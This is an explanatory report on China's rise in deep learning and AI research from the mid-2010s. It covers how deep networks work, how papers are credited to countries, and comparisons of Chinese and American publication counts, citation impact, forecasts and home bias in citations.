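# The rise of Chinese deep learning research in the mid-2010s and what it meant for AI competition and safety

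## Deep learning after 2012 and how research is credited to countries

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, and nearly all the well-known AI systems of the 2020s are built on it. China's rise in the field took place between the first surge of deep learning papers in 2013 and the Chinese government's national AI plan of July 2017. In that period, researchers in China went from a minor presence to rough parity with the United States on several measures. China has since passed the United States in volume, producing 35.91 percent of the world's AI publications in 2025 compared with 12.01 percent for the United States, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025). The rise drew the attention of both governments and added to a debate over whether AI would become a contest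 between states and whether the two research communities could still work together on making it safe.

Much of the evidence for the rise consists of paper counts, which are harder to interpret than they look. The same paper can count as Chinese, American or both, depending on a rule that the person quoting the figure may not know.

### How a deep network works

A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. In the image networks of the 2010s, that function was usually f(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. In a network that names what is in a photograph, the first layer takes the raw pixel values and the last gives a score to each possible label. A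 network is called "deep" if it has several layers between the first and the last.

The network's weights start out random, and a training program feeds it labelled photographs in small batches. After each batch, backpropagation (a procedure that became popular in the 1980s) calculates how the error depends on each weight, and the program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Over many rounds, the network learns its own features, which are detectors for edges and patches of colour in the early layers and for more complicated patterns in later ones.

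Most image networks of the period were convolutional, meaning they applied the same small filter across the whole picture. An edge looks much the same in the corner as in the middle, so separate weights for each position would be wasteful.

### AlexNet

Several groups had already trained layered networks with backpropagation in the 1980s, but networks with many layers proved very hard to train, and most computer vision researchers gave up on them. They designed features by hand instead and fed these to a simpler classifier. In 2012 the leading vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. This account comes from a later prologue to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper that settled the dispute over whether neural networks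 were useful for vision.

The ImageNet challenge was a yearly image recognition contest that ran from 2010 to 2017. Every team got the same roughly 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, and the organisers scored every entry on the same test pictures. The main measure was top-5 error, the share of test pictures for which the right label was not among the program's five best guesses. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, with eight layers of learned weights and 60 million adjustable numbers. Its error was 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up, a University of Tokyo entry that used hand-designed features. (Many accounts give AlexNet 16.4 percent, the team's score without extra training pictures.) The best entry of 2011 had an error of 25.8 percent, so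 the older approach seems to have stalled, though the organisers changed some of the categories in between.

Krizhevsky and his coauthors attributed the long wait mainly to scale, because deep networks had needed far more labelled data and computation than anyone had in the 1980s. They also found that depth mattered, since removing any one of the middle layers made the network's first guess about 2 percentage points less accurate. The data came from ImageNet, and the computation came from graphics chips, which Nvidia had opened to other uses with its CUDA software platform. Understanding AI recounts in *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* that many people were sceptical of CUDA when Nvidia announced it in 2006, and that ImageNet got little attention in its first couple of years.

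AlexNet had a close predecessor. Schmidhuber (2013), in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013*, points out that his group had trained convolutional networks on graphics chips in 2011 and won a traffic sign contest with half the error rate of humans. He has an interest in claiming priority, but the dates support his claim. The Toronto team's contribution was to win by a huge margin on a test that even the sceptics respected.

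The field then switched to deep learning very quickly. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody submitted a deep learning model to the challenge in 2010 or 2011, one team did in 2012, and by 2014 nearly all of them did. The contest's organisers, Russakovsky and colleagues, describe the same shift in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). They note that in 2013 a team from Amsterdam won the task of locating objects within a picture by using hand-designed colour descriptors, with a network only to rescore the results. A year later convolutional networks won that task too. The winning classification error fell to 6.7 percent in 2014 and 2.25 percent in 2017, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), compared with roughly 5 percent for a trained person.

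### Why newcomers could get in

Vision laboratories in America and Europe had spent years on hand-designed features, and much of that skill lost its value as the field switched to deep learning between 2012 and 2014. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018), in *Deep learning, deep change?*, connect this to a pattern that economic geographers know from other industries. Early in the life of a technology, nobody is sure which skills will be valuable, so new firms and regions can enter. Later, a standard design becomes dominant, scale becomes more important, and the activity concentrates in a few places.

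Deep learning was also unusually cheap to copy. AlexNet trained in five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming graphics cards, which cost about $500 each at release, and Krizhevsky's team put their code online. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) also released the two best networks from *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* already trained, so other groups could skip training, the most expensive step. The papers were mostly free to read as well. Klinger and colleagues found more than 55 percent of the papers in the 2017 proceedings of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, on the open preprint site arXiv. A good student in Harbin or Guangzhou could therefore read a paper the same week as a student in Toronto and run the same code on the same images.

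Russakovsky and colleagues' lists of contest teams fit this account. A team from the Harbin Institute of Technology entered in 2010 and came last of eleven, with an error of 78.7 percent. None of the six teams in 2012 came from mainland China, but six of the 24 in 2013 did, as did about ten of the 32 listed for 2014. Four of the six Chinese teams in 2013 included a laboratory belonging to Microsoft or the French telephone company Orange, so the count depends on what makes a piece of research Chinese.

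By one measure, deep learning research became easier to enter worldwide around 2012. Klinger and colleagues found that the top ten countries' share of well-cited deep learning papers dropped suddenly at about that time and then rose again. They are cautious about the cause because computer science as a whole showed a similar pattern, which may only reflect the spread of arXiv.

China was also already active in deep learning before 2012. The same study measures specialisation by dividing deep learning's share of a country's computer science papers by its share across all countries, so a value above 1 means the country leans towards the field. After 2012, China had the highest value among the most active countries, and that value had changed little from earlier years. Researchers in China seem to have been already inclined to use cheap chips and free code when these became available.

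### From AlexNet to the State Council plan

- **Autumn 2012:** AlexNet wins the ImageNet challenge.
- **2013:** The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence meets in China for the first time, in Beijing.
- **December 2013:** Yangqing Jia, a doctoral student at Berkeley, releases Caffe, free software for building convolutional networks.
- **September 2014:** Simonyan and Zisserman publish their very deep networks.
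- **December 2015:** Researchers at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory publish ResNet, that year's ImageNet winner.
- **March 2016:** Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol.
- **October 2016:** The White House publishes a research plan with a chart that puts China ahead in deep learning articles.
- **July 2017:** The ImageNet challenge ends its run.
- **20 July 2017:** China's State Council issues its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

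### Which papers get into the count

Before researchers can credit deep learning papers to countries, they have to identify those papers, usually with a keyword search. In *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2020) searched the titles, abstracts and keywords in Scopus, a large database of scholarly publications. They acknowledged that "transfer learning" brought in psychology papers, and they worried more about "logistic regression", which researchers in many other sciences use as an ordinary statistical tool.

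There are ways to correct for this. For *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the publisher Elsevier searched for about 800 terms and ran the results through a classifier. One input to the classifier was a score that gave each record 5 points per core term, 3 per medium term and 1 per weak term. Instead of a word list, Klinger and colleagues used an algorithm that sorted words that tend to appear together into 28 groups. Two of the groups concerned deep learning, and they used these to identify about 15,000 papers.

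The apparent start of China's rise can shift by a decade depending on the search terms used to count papers. *Deep Learning in Science* (2020) searches for neural networks generally and finds that China was already the most prolific country in 2000–2009, with about 20,000 documents, though it notes that some of these may concern shallow networks with a single hidden layer. A search only for "deep learning", a phrase few people used before 2012, will show a sudden surge in the mid-2010s. Both results can be correct because they measure different things, but the broader search suggests that part of the surge came from researchers adopting a new name for neural network research.

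A country's paper count also depends on which types of publication are included. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, but the White House plan counted only journal articles. AlexNet, the most influential paper in the field, appeared in conference proceedings in December 2012, so a count of journal articles would have missed it until the magazine *Communications of the ACM* reprinted it in 2017.

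Counts that rely on English-language databases leave out a great deal of Chinese work. Ish and colleagues searched Scopus for "machine learning" and found 4,365 papers with Chinese affiliations, while a search for the Mandarin term in CNKI, a Chinese repository, returned 10,733. They read this as rough parity between the English and Mandarin literatures, but that seems inaccurate, since the second count is about two and a half times the first. These totals don't measure the quality of the work.

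### Who gets the credit

Most studies use an affiliation count, which credits a paper to the country where its authors' institutions are. Scopus works this way. A paper from Microsoft's Beijing laboratory therefore counts as Chinese, and one by a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts as American. An origin count credits a paper to the country its authors come from, usually judged by where they took their first degree. This takes more work because publication databases do not normally record degrees, so someone has to look up each author's career.

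A paper with authors in two countries can be credited in two ways. Full counting gives each country a whole credit, while fractional counting splits one credit between them. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (Waltman, 2015) notes that full counting makes national totals add up to more than the world's actual output, but is defensible as a measure of participation. Full counting also raises citation averages, because it gives more weight to international papers, which tend to attract more citations. *The Leiden Ranking 2011/2012* (2012), which presents a ranking of universities, prefers fractional counting for that reason and because full counting counts joint papers more than once.

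A paper might have two authors at Tsinghua University in Beijing and one at Stanford, all of whom took their first degrees in China.

| Rule | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation, full, one credit per country | 1 | 1 |
| Affiliation, full, one credit per author | 2 | 1 |
| Affiliation, fractional by author | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Affiliation, fractional by organisation or country | 1/2 | 1/2 |
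| First author only, if at Tsinghua | 1 | 0 |
| First author only, if at Stanford | 0 | 1 |
| Origin, full (per country) or fractional | 1 | 0 |

Some studies divide the credit for a paper by address, so the result can depend on how the paper lists its affiliations. If it lists Tsinghua once and one foreign institution, each country gets half the credit, but if it lists two Tsinghua departments separately, China gets two thirds. Neither country gets any credit if the paper doesn't contain the keyword the study searches for.

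Many of these differences average out over thousands of papers. Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, compared full counting with six alternatives for 25 countries and found that the alternatives agreed closely with one another. The widest gap among the alternatives was for Scotland, which had 15,356 publications when countries shared the credit equally and 14,500 when only the first author counted, a difference of 6 percent. Whether to use full counting matters more than which alternative to use. But all seven methods assign credit by affiliation, so the result doesn't show what happens under an origin count, which gives the United States no credit for the Stanford author.

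Studies often don't state the rule they use to credit papers to countries. *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (Gauffriau, 2020) found no common standard for describing counting methods, so two published totals for China can disagree without either containing a mistake.

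## How many papers China published

### The White House charts

In October 2016 the US government published two charts of deep learning papers by country, and China was ahead of the United States in both. They appear in *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, a White House document from the National Science and Technology Council that is mostly about which AI research the federal government should fund. The data came from a search of the Web of Science Core Collection, a database of scholarly publications, for "deep learning" or "deep neural net" on 30 August 2016. The first chart covers every publication found, and the second covers only those cited at least once. The plan concludes that articles mentioning deep learning increased sixfold between 2013 and 2015, and that the United States no longer led the world in such articles, even when only cited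 ones were counted.

In *The US used to be the world leader in this key area*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Hutt read the first chart as showing about 350 Chinese and 260 American articles in 2015, with China ahead since mid-2013. China's 2015 lead of about 90 articles, or 35 percent, was large in relative terms but concerned a tiny part of AI research. Elsevier counted more than 60,000 AI papers worldwide in 2017, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, de Kleijn-Lloyd's (2019) presentation of the publisher's study of the field.

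Sixfold growth in two years means the number of papers multiplied by about 2.4 each year. AI research as a whole grew by nearly 13 percent a year from 2013 to 2017, according to Elsevier figures reported in Caixin Global's *China is Top Producer of AI Papers, But Researchers Are ‘Isolated’*. Universities can't train new researchers fast enough to more than double a field every year, which is another sign that part of the surge came from existing researchers changing their topic or what they called it.

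The plan is inconsistent about what the charts count. Its text and captions refer to journal articles, which would exclude conference papers. But the footnotes describe a search for "any publication", and the Core Collection includes conference proceedings, so the charts may include conference papers and be mislabelled. The footnotes also don't explain how papers with authors in several countries were credited.

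One citation is an easy threshold to meet, because authors can cite their own earlier work and the footnote contains no rule against that. The second chart shows that China's lead in the first wasn't due only to papers that nobody ever cited, but it doesn't show which country produced the more influential papers.

### Growth before and after parity

The White House charts cover only a few years, but Ish, Lohn and Curriden of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, counted AI papers back to 1962 for the United States and 1981 for China in *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*. They took 64 keywords from the documentation of scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, and from the 2018 programmes of three large AI conferences. For each year up to 2018, they counted the papers for each keyword in the Scopus database and added up the 64 counts.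 A paper with two of the keywords counts twice, which they accepted as an approximation.

Both countries' totals grew at a roughly constant percentage rate for long periods. To measure the rate, Ish and colleagues fitted straight lines to the natural logarithm of the total:

ln n(y) = m·y + b

Here n(y) is the number of papers in year y, and a slope of m means annual growth of e^m − 1. The American slope is 0.1047, or 11 percent a year, which doubles output every 6.6 years. The Chinese slope starts at 0.2935, or 34 percent a year, which doubles output every 2.4 years. They let the Chinese slope change when China's total first matched the American one, which they placed in mid-2008 by interpolating between the 2008 and 2009 totals. The Chinese slope then fell by 0.2210 to 0.0725, or about 7.5 percent a year.

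The paper's abstract describes the two countries' growth after parity as similar. But the fitted rates imply that the United States pulled ahead again, by about a third by 2018 if the two lines met in 2008. This reading is probably too literal, because the American rate is an average over more than fifty years and may not describe the 2010s. Other databases, though, also show China losing ground after about 2010.

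To explain why China's growth slowed just as it caught up, Ish and colleagues suggest that something outside both countries may have limited them, such as the number of journals willing to publish on these topics. Another possible explanation is a temporary rise in conferences. Elsevier's *Artificial intelligence* (2019), a digest of its study for the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, says that "a glut of conferences" somewhat inflated China's output in 2008–2012. Elsevier and the RAND team both used Scopus, so the same glut may have affected RAND's counts. If it pushed up the Chinese totals around 2008 and then faded, it would make the crossing look a little early and the growth afterwards look slow.

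### Three years between two catch-up dates

Ish and colleagues also measured how many years China was behind the United States on each topic. The lag for a given keyword and year is the number of years until China's annual output first matched or exceeded the American output of that year. In 1987, for example, the United States produced 75 papers with the keyword "neural network". China didn't produce that many in a year until 1993, when it produced 220, so the lag for 1987 is six years. The average lag across keywords shrank by about 0.6 years a year and reached zero around mid-2011, three years after China's total output passed the American total.

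The dates differ because the total gives more weight to topics with many papers, while the average lag gives every keyword the same weight. China concentrated heavily on neural networks during its fastest growth. If the United States publishes 100 papers on neural networks and 100 on another topic, while China publishes 250 and 20, China is ahead by 270 to 200 in total but may still be years behind on the second topic.

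The rate at which the lag shrank supports this explanation. If every topic had grown at the same rate as its country's total, China would have needed only 0.36 years (0.1047/0.2935) to match a year of American growth, and the lag would have shrunk by 0.64 years every year. It actually shrank by 0.60 years per year, a difference of more than five standard errors, so China was catching up on the typical topic more slowly than its total output implied.

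Even mid-2011 may be too early, because the average lag leaves out any keyword on which China had not reached the American level by 2018, when the data end. The topics on which China was furthest behind are therefore the most likely to be missing.

### What the papers were about

Ish and colleagues compared what the two countries worked on by calculating each keyword's share of a country's papers in a given year. They then added up the absolute differences between two sets of shares and halved the sum. The result is 0 if the two mixes of topics are identical and 1 if they have no keywords in common.

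The mix of AI research topics in both China and the United States shifted around 1990, when neural networks became popular, and the shift was much sharper in China. American researchers lost interest in neural networks around 2000, while Chinese researchers did so more slowly, so China's mix of topics in the 2000s was closer to America's in the 1990s than to America's in the 2000s. The two countries' mixes became much more similar after 2010, but in 2018 neural networks still made up a larger share of China's papers than any single topic did of America's.

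Chinese researchers kept working on neural networks in the 2000s, which makes them look behind on this measure but may have been an advantage once the field turned to neural networks after 2012. This fits with Klinger and colleagues' finding that China already specialised in deep learning before 2012, though many of the older papers may have been about shallow networks.

Chinese research as a whole became much less varied in the 1990s but eventually grew more varied than American research. Ish and colleagues measured the variety of topics with entropy, which would be 0 if a country published on only one keyword and about 4.16 if it published equally on all 64.

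All of these results leave out papers in Chinese. Ish and colleagues thought they had probably underestimated China's output significantly, and they cite Xie and Freeman, who found many uncounted Chinese-language papers across science in general. For "machine learning", adding the Mandarin papers in CNKI to China's papers in Scopus multiplies China's count by about 3.5. If the same had been true for every keyword and year, China would have passed the United States six or seven years earlier, in about 2002. This estimate relies on one keyword, and the share of papers written in Chinese has surely changed over time, so it mainly shows how sensitive the date is to leaving these papers out.

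### When China passed the United States

Most other studies of AI as a whole find that China caught up with the United States in number of papers before 2008. In *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, Jason Hung uses the open database OpenAlex, splits credit for joint papers, and finds that China reached the American level between 2005 and 2006. Cady and Etzioni, who include papers written in Chinese, put the date at 2006 in *China May Overtake US in AI Research*. Elsevier's study puts it at 2004, according to DataCenterNews' *China to usurp Europe in becoming AI research world leader* (2018).

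| Count | Database | What it covers | China passes the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier, reported by DataCenterNews | Scopus | AI, identified by a classifier | 2004 |
| Hung | OpenAlex | AI and machine learning, credit split | 2005–2006 |
| Cady and Etzioni | Microsoft Academic Graph | AI, including papers in Chinese | 2006 |
| Ish and colleagues, total papers | Scopus | 64 keywords, English only | mid-2008 |
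| Ish and colleagues, average lag | Scopus | 64 keywords, equal weight | mid-2011 |
| National Science and Technology Council | Web of Science | Deep learning only | about mid-2013 |

The dates differ mostly because the studies counted papers on different subjects. Few people used the phrase "deep learning" before 2012, so no country could have taken a meaningful lead in it much before 2013. By then, China had been publishing more AI papers than the United States for several years, by most counts. Anyone who took the White House charts as the moment China overtook the United States in AI papers was therefore two to nine years late, depending on the study.

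Among the studies of AI as a whole, the difference between the 2006 and 2008 dates is probably due partly to language, since Cady and Etzioni include papers in Chinese and Ish and colleagues at RAND do not. Ish and colleagues used the same data for their mid-2008 and mid-2011 dates, so that three-year difference comes entirely from how they weighted the topics.

The 2004 date looks doubtful. De Kleijn-Lloyd's presentation of the Elsevier study gives the United States 20 percent of the world's AI papers in 2003–2007 and China 18 percent. If China had been ahead from 2004 onwards, the United States would have needed an enormous lead in 2003 to have the larger share over all five years. China may have passed the United States in 2004 and then fallen behind again, or the article may have simplified Elsevier's findings.

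A single date also gives the impression that China moved ahead once and stayed there, which isn't what Hung's figures show:

| Share of the world's AI papers (%) | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.9 | 18.3 | 28.7 | 17.0 | 20.6 | 35.9 |
| United States | 27.6 | 22.9 | 14.9 | 15.6 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| European Union (27 countries) | 29.5 | 22.3 | 23.0 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 12.4 |

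China's share of all AI papers peaked in 2009, fell until 2016 and then started to rise again. In 2016 and 2017 China and the United States were almost level. China was therefore losing most of its lead in AI papers overall in the same years that it took the lead in deep learning papers. Hung also looked for the year in which each country's trend changed most, by fitting one straight line before each possible year and another after it. For China that year was 2012, which he interprets as the end of the first expansion, not the beginning of the present one.

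Elsevier's figures show a much milder decline in China's share, from 26 percent in 2008–2012 to 24 percent in 2013–2017. The end of the conference glut may account for some of the decline. Other countries' output was also growing quickly, so China's share could fall even if its researchers weren't publishing less. In Hung's data, India's share rose from 3.6 percent in 2010 to 8.2 percent in 2015. Not every database shows a near-tie between China and the United States. GeekWire reported that in Cady and Etzioni's data, China never fell below the American total after 2006.

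Comparing only China and the United States also leaves out Europe, which published the most AI papers in the mid-2010s. Elsevier, which counted 44 countries as Europe, put their share of the world's AI papers in 2013–2017 at 30 percent, compared with 24 percent for China and 17 percent for the United States. In Hung's data, the 27 countries of the European Union were six percentage points ahead of China in 2015.

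### The counts up to 2025

In 2020, China's share of AI papers in Hung's data was only about two percentage points higher than America's. By 2025 it was three times America's. Most of China's present lead in volume therefore dates from the 2020s and did not exist at the time of the White House plan.

Other recent counts also show China well ahead, but by a lower ratio. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers* also uses OpenAlex data for 2025, and finds that China appears on roughly twice as many papers as the United States. The main difference is that Poleg gives each country full credit for a joint paper. Suppose 60 papers have only Chinese authors, 15 have only American authors and 15 have both. If each country gets half the credit for the joint papers, China leads by 67.5 to 22.5, or three to one. With full credit, it leads by 75 to 30, or two and a half to one. Poleg also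 counts only articles and identifies AI papers differently, which could explain the rest of the gap between the ratios.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, also gives full credit. It counts 459,932 AI articles with Chinese affiliations from 2019 to 2024 and 261,681 with American ones, a ratio of about 1.8 to one. Over that period, China's annual output grew by 119 percent and America's by 35 percent. If both grew steadily, the ratio was about 1.3 to one in 2019 and 2.2 to one in 2024. ETO's *The state of global AI research* put China at 25 percent of the world's articles for 2017–2022 and the United States at 18 percent. For 2019–2024, China is still at 25 percent, while the United States is at 14 percent and India at 10 percent. ETO improved its affiliation data between the two editions, which may account for some of the American decline.

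These figures probably understate China's output. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) republishes yearly counts from the same Georgetown group and notes that they include only articles with an English title or abstract, and that the underlying sources lack many Chinese journals.

A fourth count, from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, covers English-language AI papers within computer science. China published 17.8 percent of the 2024 total and the United States 7.3 percent, a ratio of 2.4 to one. Both shares look low because the country is unknown for 39.3 percent of the papers. Among papers with a known country, China has about 29 percent and the United States 12. The United States would match China only if it had published more than a quarter of the unlabelled papers and China none, which seems very unlikely. But the missing labels make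 year-to-year changes unreliable. The American share fell by three percentage points in 2024, just as the unknown share jumped, which Stanford HAI attributes to changes in the database's records.

| Count | Period | Credit for joint papers | China to US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hung | 2025 | Split | 3.0 to 1 |
| Poleg | 2025 | Full | about 2 to 1 |
| Stanford HAI | 2024 | Full | 2.4 to 1 |
| ETO | 2019–2024 | Full | 1.8 to 1 |

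According to Ellis (2025), in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, Daniel Hook, chief executive of the research data company Digital Science, found that China's output of AI papers in 2024 matched that of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union combined. Hook counts only 60,000 papers worldwide for that year, while Stanford HAI counts about 258,000, so the two evidently define an AI paper very differently. China's lead is more convincing because both counts show it.

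China's lead also varies widely by topic. In the August 2026 data update described in ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, 19 percent of articles about autonomy, which includes self-driving vehicles, have Chinese affiliations and 18 percent have American ones. In AI for medicine, which makes up roughly a tenth of English-language AI research, the United States leads by 21 percent to 15 percent.

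Part of the American decline may reflect researchers moving from universities to technology companies. Hung cites work by Jurowetzki and colleagues, which found that deep learning specialists are among the AI researchers most likely to make this move. Company research is less likely to appear in OpenAlex, so a researcher who leaves Stanford for a private laboratory may disappear from the American count while doing much the same work. Hung doesn't test this explanation, and OpenAlex records an institution for only about half of AI publications.

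## How often the papers were cited

### Average citations

China led in the number of AI papers, but other researchers cited its papers less often than those from many other countries. Times Higher Education, a British magazine about universities, compared countries' AI research from 2011 to 2015 using Elsevier's Scopus database. China published just over 41,000 papers and the United States almost 25,500, but China ranked 34th in field-weighted citation impact, while the United States ranked fourth.

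Field-weighted citation impact compares the citations each paper receives with the average for papers of the same subject and year. Without this correction, older papers would look better simply because they have had longer to collect citations, as would papers in subjects with long reference lists. A country's score is the average over its N papers:

FWCI = (1/N) · Σ (cᵢ / eᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the number of citations paper i received and eᵢ is the average for comparable papers, so a score of 1 is the world average. The American score of 1.79 means that American AI papers received 79 percent more citations than comparable papers worldwide. The highest scores were those of Switzerland (2.71), Singapore (2.24) and Hong Kong (2.00), which Times Higher Education listed separately from mainland China. Each of the three published fewer than 2,500 papers. Among mainland Chinese institutions with more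 than 500 AI papers, only the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences scored above the world average. Its score of 2.26 was close to the University of Southern California's 2.35.

The published ranking stops at tenth place, so it doesn't include China's score. But multiplying the number of papers by their average impact gives about 45,600 for the United States, and China would have needed an average of 1.11 to match that. This seems unlikely if only one of its large institutions was above 1. On this measure, American AI research was probably more influential in total as well as per paper, even though the United States published almost 40 percent fewer papers.

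Six years later, the totals were about equal. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (Min, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar measure for 2017–2021 from another database, Web of Science. Excluding joint papers, it counts 67,988 papers for the United States, with an average impact of 2.5, and 107,112 for China, with an average of 1.6. Multiplying the number of papers by their average impact gives about 170,000 for the United States and 171,000 for China. China's average was still much lower, but it had enough papers to make up the difference.

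Average citations per paper can understate the influence of a country whose output is growing quickly. If a country publishes 1,000 good papers and then adds 1,000 that nobody cites, its average halves, even though the good papers are as influential as before. China's output around 2010 included a glut of conference papers, which may partly explain its low average.

### The Allen Institute's forecasts

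Counting only the most-cited papers avoids this problem, because weak papers don't lower the count. Cady and Etzioni, of the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit in Seattle, did this in 2019. They took more than two million AI papers published through 2018 from the Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of scholarly publications, and ranked each year's papers by estimated citations.

The rules for assigning papers to countries were rough. An institution counted as American if its website ended in .edu or .com. It counted as Chinese if its website ended in .cn or .hk, or if its name contained "China", "Chinese" or one of eleven words such as "Beijing", "Wuhan" and "Tsinghua". A paper counted for a country if any of its authors worked at one of that country's institutions, and papers written in Simplified Chinese also counted as Chinese. Only about 5.5 percent of either country's papers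 counted for both.

These rules count Alibaba, a Chinese company with a .com website, as American, and they miss the Allen Institute itself, whose website ends in .org. Cady and Etzioni noticed that Microsoft's Beijing laboratory was missing from their list of leading Chinese institutions and suspected a defect in the database. The cause may instead be their own rule, since Microsoft's website ends in .com. If so, they counted ResNet, the laboratory's 2015 ImageNet winner, as American. Only 5.2 percent of American papers had a .com affiliation, so the effect on the totals is small, but it could be larger among the most-cited papers if companies wrote many of them.

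The American share of the most-cited 10 percent of papers fell from 47 percent in 1982 to 29 percent in 2018, while China's share rose to 26.5 percent. Cady and Etzioni fitted a straight line to the last five years of each country's data and extended the lines until they crossed. They forecast that China would overtake the United States in the most-cited 50 percent of papers in 2019, in the top 10 percent in early 2020 and in the top 1 percent in 2025.

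Five data points are very few for a forecast, and the last was the least reliable because the database dated from February 2019, when a paper published in December 2018 had had about two months to collect citations. MIT Technology Review reported that Kai-Fu Lee, an AI investor who had set up Microsoft's and Google's outposts in China, thought the study might overstate China's progress. He saw "definitely momentum" but expected it to take longer. Etzioni called the results a wake-up call for the US government and wanted more research funding and visas for AI students.

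### What happened to the forecasts

In 2019, China overtook the United States in the number of papers among the most-cited 10 percent of AI research, slightly earlier than Cady and Etzioni had forecast. This date comes from a count by Elsevier and the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reported in KrASIA's *China trounces US in AI research output and quality*. In 2012 the United States had 629 of these papers and China had 425. By 2021 China had 7,401, about 70 percent more than the United States. Poleg, in *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research*, also finds China ahead in the top 10 percent, using OpenAlex data up to 2022.

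The forecast for the top 50 percent is harder to check directly, but it was almost certainly right. By 2019 China led in both total papers and the top 10 percent, so it was unlikely to be behind in the top half.

The forecast date of 2025 for the top 1 percent was too late, probably by at least three years. Min and colleagues found that 3.3 percent of China's papers and 4.9 percent of America's from 2017–2021 were in the top 1 percent, again leaving out joint papers. Multiplied by each country's output, that is about 3,500 Chinese papers and 3,300 American ones, so China was already slightly ahead over the five years as a whole. Wagner (2023), in *China now publishes more high-quality science than any other nation*, found that Chinese papers outnumbered American ones by two to one in the top 1 percent of AI research in 2022. The exact ratio is uncertain because Wagner published it in January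 2023, when many of the 2022 papers had been out for only a few months. Etzioni had already changed the forecast date to 2023 in a 2021 update with Yang, which Min and colleagues cite.

| Papers | Forecast for China to pass the US | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 percent | 2019 | Almost certainly correct |
| Top 10 percent | Early 2020 | 2019 |
| Top 1 percent | 2025 | Probably by 2022 |

None of these checks uses the Microsoft Academic Graph, the dataset behind the original forecasts, because it no longer exists. In a forecasting contest in September 2021, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked people to predict the ratio of Chinese to American papers in the top 1 percent over three years. The administrators voided the question four months later because the same dataset was no longer available.

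Lee was therefore wrong about the timing, at least for these thresholds. China passed the United States in the number of highly cited papers, but not in the proportion of its papers that were highly cited. In the Nikkei count, China had 43,000 papers in 2021, and about 17 percent of them were among the 10 percent most cited. The United States had roughly half as many papers, but about 20 percent of them were in that group.

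### The Georgetown comparison

*Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers the top 5 percent of AI papers by citations and where those citations came from. In 2010 China produced half as many of these papers as the United States, and by 2019 it produced about the same number. Together the two countries published about 65 percent of the world's highly cited AI research.

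CSET included preprints, papers that researchers post online without peer review. Private laboratories often announce results this way, and most of the publications OpenAI listed on its website were preprints. Counting only journal and conference papers would have left out much of this work and probably made the United States look weaker. China reached parity even with preprints included.

The two countries' highly cited papers focused on different topics. China's were disproportionately about general-purpose computer vision, which was a very large part of the field in the 2010s, and about uses of AI in surveillance and industry. The American ones were more often about new deep learning algorithms, such as transformers (the type of network behind modern language models), and about AI ethics and safety. Even when the two countries had equal numbers of highly cited papers, they were therefore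 not equally strong in every part of the field.

Highly cited Chinese papers received only 35 percent of their citations from outside China. The United States was still ahead in citations from abroad, and CSET links this lead to closer US ties with other leading producers of AI research. China's parity with the United States in 2019 therefore depended partly on Chinese researchers citing one another.

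### Home bias

Researchers everywhere cite work from their own country more than its quality explains, a tendency called home bias. They know their colleagues' work from seminars and shared students, and may want to please senior people who will review their grants. Home bias raises the citation counts of a large research community more than those of a small one.

For example, suppose that researchers in a large country write 40,000 papers a year, those in a small country write 10,000, and those in the rest of the world write 50,000. The two countries each have one leading paper, and the papers are equally good. If 1 percent of all new papers cite each of them, both receive 1,000 citations. But if 3 percent of papers at home and 1 percent of papers abroad cite them, the large country's paper receives 1,800 and the small country's receives 1,200. The large country's paper is then much more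 likely to be among the most-cited 1 percent, even though researchers in both countries favor papers from their own country equally.

A high share of citations from home is not enough to show bias, however. If nobody cared about nationality, a country that wrote 30 percent of the world's papers would still receive about 30 percent of its citations from home. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, therefore subtract a country's share of the world's publications from its share of home citations:

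home bias = (home citations / all citations received) − (country's publications / world publications)

They applied this to 3.75 million articles published in 461 leading journals in 20 scientific fields from 2000 to 2021. Chinese articles received 57.2 percent of their citations from China, and American articles received 37.1 percent from the United States. After the subtraction, China's home bias was 42.3 percentage points, the largest of any major country, compared with 15.9 for the United States. China had the largest bias in 18 of the 20 fields, and neither geographic distance nor language explained it.

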